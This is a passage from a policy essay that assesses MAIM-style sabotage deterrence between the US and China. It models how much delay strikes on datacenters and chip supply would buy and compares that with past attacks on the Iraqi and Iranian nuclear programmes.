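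The opposing view is that a delay gained by force is less useful. An attack shows the target that its rival is an immediate danger. The target is then likely to move its AI work into fortified sites under military control, prioritize capabilities that would defeat the attacker, and look for ways around any inspections it has accepted under duress. Safety researchers would find it harder to share results or argue for caution. If the target won the race, it would also have less reason to be generous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that a state would use a decisive AI advantage to undermine another country's survival. Repeated attacks give the target a motive to do this.

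How much this matters depends on what the attacker does. A threat that works without an attack leaves less bitterness, and one cyberattack that killed nobody, followed by an offer of mutual limits, might get talks started. It is much harder to imagine inspectors moving freely between two countries during a campaign like the one in the worked example, where a successful attack every two years yields 18 years of delay. The longer the delay that sabotage alone must provide, the less likely the two sides are to use that time for anything except preparing for the next attack.

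## How much time an attack would buy

The worked examples so far assumed that a successful attack delays a rival by two years. Whether that is realistic depends on how fast the rival could replace its losses and how hard it would try. Chip forecasts give some idea of how fast it could replace them. The closest precedents for how hard it would try are attacks on nuclear programmes, including Iran's, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to MAIM.

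### A model of strikes on compute

One quantitative model estimates how physical strikes would affect American and Chinese compute, the computing power available for training and running AI. For each country, it compares a timeline with an attack to one without. The delay is the extra time the attacked country would need to train a system of a given ability, such as a superintelligence or an AI that surpasses human AI researchers.

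The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a given system, effective compute doubles with the same chips. Strikes on datacenters don't erase methods that researchers have already found, but they slow the discovery of new ones, because researchers need compute to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that help design them.

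The baseline combines a forecast of global compute growth with data from the research group Epoch AI on where the chips are. It also uses a model from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to predict how much faster algorithms improve as compute grows. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. This falls to 9% by the time of an attack, assuming tighter controls partly cut off its chip imports, smuggling and remote use of chips abroad.

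There are three levels of attack. Minimal attacks hit either the largest datacenters or the chip supply chain, and medium attacks hit both. In a maximal attack, the attacker also destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever comes online each month.

Destroying datacenters alone causes little delay. Even a country that loses 90% of its compute soon replaces most of it, because on current trends it adds more compute each year than the year before. Attacks on chip supply cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Perhaps ten factories make and package the most advanced chips, and losing them would probably remove more than 90% of new supply for years. But attacking chip supply works mainly if the attack comes early, because by the time there is clear evidence of very powerful AI, the target has already installed most of the compute it needs.

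A medium attack doesn't raise the peak delay much, but it stays effective until later, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. Only the maximal attack slows progress a lot. It prevents most new chips from being made, then destroys most of those that reach a datacenter.

The case for hitting chip supply resembles an old theory of air power. According to a Just Security article on the Iran war, American air strategists once taught that precise strikes on a few parts of a modern war economy could bring down the whole, because the parts depend on each other. Nobody had tested this claim when they made it. The theory may suit chipmaking better than most industries because chipmaking is unusually concentrated, but that is also untested.

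The target can also make better use of the compute that survives. In the model, a government can give the leading AI company nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute, and the company stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly offsets a medium attack. Suppose the company owned 20% of national compute and used 37% of that to serve customers, leaving 12.6% of the national total for research. If an attack destroys 90% of the country's compute and the company receives nine-tenths of the rest, it still has 9% of the original total for research.

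If a government responded to an attack on chip supply alone by pooling its compute, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow American AI, might therefore speed up the most advanced American project. However, a government can pool its compute only once, so doing this would help less against a second attack, and businesses that relied on the same chips would lose them.

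The model suggests that strikes on compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay would be at most three years in any scenario. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large attack, but generous for an attack on datacenters alone.

An intelligence recursion, Hendrycks's example of a red line for MAIM, would trigger an attack close to superintelligence, when strikes buy the least time. Red lines at chipmaking or large datacenters, which Abecassis of MIRI prefers, would trigger an attack earlier, when it could buy more. But the evidence of danger would also be weaker then, and few governments would risk a war over chip factories without something more alarming to justify it.

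These estimates could be wrong in either direction. They cover only compute, not covert sabotage or cyberattacks, which come earlier on the MAIM escalation ladder and whose effects nobody has measured well. They also assume that the target keeps paying for construction on its original schedule. Investors and insurers would probably avoid datacenters that might be bombed, so the delay could be longer unless the government paid instead. The three-year ceiling depends on AI rapidly accelerating its own development. If that feedback is weaker than forecast, hardware will matter for longer and strikes will cause longer delays.

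An attack on this scale may also be too difficult to carry out. The model includes several dozen targets, fewer than the hundreds Mazarr has in mind, but each site may contain several buildings that an attacker would have to hit separately. The attack looks almost infeasible for China, which would face far more targets than the United States would, has a military much less able to strike overseas, and would damage its own supply of imported chips by attacking the factories that make them.

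### How lost compute comes back

Some simple arithmetic, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, shows why a single strike on datacenters achieves so little. Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that a state's total stock of compute grows at the same rate and equals 1 when an attack destroys 90% of it. If the chip factories survive and deliveries continue as planned, then after t years the state has

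2.5^t − 0.9

instead of 2.5^t. It returns to its old level when 2.5^t = 1.9, which takes 0.7 years, or about eight months.

Catching up takes longer, because without the attack the state would have kept growing. Its lag is the time since it would have reached its present level on the original path:

t − ln(2.5^t − 0.9) / ln 2.5

Immediately after the attack, the state has as much compute as it had 2.5 years earlier. A year later, it has 1.6 times its pre-attack compute instead of 2.5 times, which puts it about six months behind where it would have been. After two years, it has 5.35 times instead of 6.25 times, and the lag is about two months. The lag shrinks because the chips it lost would by then be a small share of the total.

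The table compares this with two other attacks. In one, the attacker also destroys 90% of all new chips. In the other, existing compute is untouched but chip production stops for two years and then resumes where it left off.

| Time since the attack | Lag if 90% of compute is destroyed once | Lag if 90% of new chips are destroyed too | Lag if chip production stops for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
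| None | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | None |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 2 months | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | Under 1 month | 2.5 years | 2 years |

Lost production causes a lasting lag, unlike the temporary one caused by lost chips. Even under continued destruction, a state that always has a tenth of its planned compute would keep advancing, 2.5 years behind schedule. Keeping it five years behind would require destroying 99% of its chips, old and new. In reality the delay would grow somewhat, since a state short of compute would also improve its algorithms more slowly.

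Recovery time depends heavily on the growth rate. At 1.5-fold growth a year, regaining the old level would take about 19 months instead of eight. Such slow growth is plausible, since the rate has already fallen from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. These estimates also assume that buildings and power will be ready for the new chips. Even a state that recovers quickly would lose research time. At 2.5-fold growth, it would lose 55% of the computation it had planned for the first year.

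As a rough check, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about one to two years. This is shorter than the initial 2.5-year lag in the example, but of the same order of magnitude. It suggests that a state that lost 90% of its compute would fall behind by a year or two at first, and by much less once deliveries resumed.

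### What happened in tabletop exercises

Abecassis reports similar results from two exercises in which people play governments, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. When MIRI published his essay in April 2025, he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development.

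Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited. Tabletop exercises are also weak evidence of how much damage a cyberattack would do, because someone has to decide what the attack achieves. They are better evidence of how people respond, and here the players continued despite the sabotage. Abecassis calls the result a stable dynamic, which gives MAIM's proponents some support, since mutual sabotage slowed AI and not every game ended in war.

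*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials with that belief seem unlikely to slow down in response to an attack.

### Whether attacked states give up

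Governments have faced a comparable choice after attacks on their nuclear programmes. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that had not yet begun operating. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid pushed Iraq towards a slower and technically harder route to a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, although the programme had been very inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

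If Braut-Hegghammer is right, it is hard to say the raid bought any time. Iraq lost a reactor that might have helped it build a bomb, but it became much more determined to build one. The case for the raid is stronger if Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway, but nobody can know that for certain.

Stuxnet had a more limited effect. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost and continued enriching uranium. A 2015 agreement then restrained the programme for several years by capping enrichment and giving inspectors access, until the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits. This history gives proponents of MAIM some support, since pressure on Iran, including sabotage and sanctions, came before the agreement, but it is difficult to tell how much the sabotage contributed.

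The attacks on Iran since 2025 have been far larger. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan. Iran has declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, but has never let inspectors visit it. Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

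Estimates of the resulting delay are vague. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) put it at three to five years, but this was a commentator's judgment rather than an official assessment. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli analyst interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thought the delay was significant but said that Iran still had the resources to rebuild. In August, *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) reported that officials and experts believed the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it.

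Much of the uncertainty concerns the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few more weeks of processing. The agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

Iran has therefore not given up, at least in any way that outsiders can confirm. It is less clear whether it is trying harder. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, which could mean that it is secretly rebuilding or that it fears inspections would give its enemies a list of targets. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* described new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

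Without inspections, a rebuilt project is also harder to find and attack again. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). American and Israeli intelligence may know more, but the attacks have left the rest of the world knowing less about the programme than it did before.

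### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI projects, like Iran's nuclear programme, are hard to destroy because important parts of them can survive an attack. Former intelligence and security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) say that Iran still has its enriched uranium, advanced centrifuges and expertise. An AI developer that lost a datacenter would keep its engineers and algorithms. It would probably keep its trained models too, since copies are much easier to move and hide than hundreds of kilograms of uranium.

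Unlike Iran's centrifuges, AI chips have a large worldwide market, so a state could replace lost chips quickly as long as the factories that make them survived. If the factories were destroyed too, the state might recover more slowly than Iran, which builds its own centrifuges. Large datacenters are also harder to hide than centrifuge halls because they need so much power and cooling. An attacker would therefore find a rebuilt training site more easily than a rebuilt enrichment plant, though it might not know what was running inside.

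Iran needs a fixed amount of uranium for a bomb, and it would still have a nuclear weapon if it finished four years late. But a delayed AI project can lose its lead, so sabotage may deter more strongly in AI than the nuclear cases suggest, unless both sides are delayed equally.

The comparison with Iran helps the proponents least on retaliation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice in under nine months. Iran was much weaker than either China or the United States and had no known nuclear weapons, yet its nuclear programme survived. Another round of strikes on Iran would carry serious risks, but a nuclear reply would not be one of them, whereas even the first missile fired at a Chinese or American datacenter would risk one.
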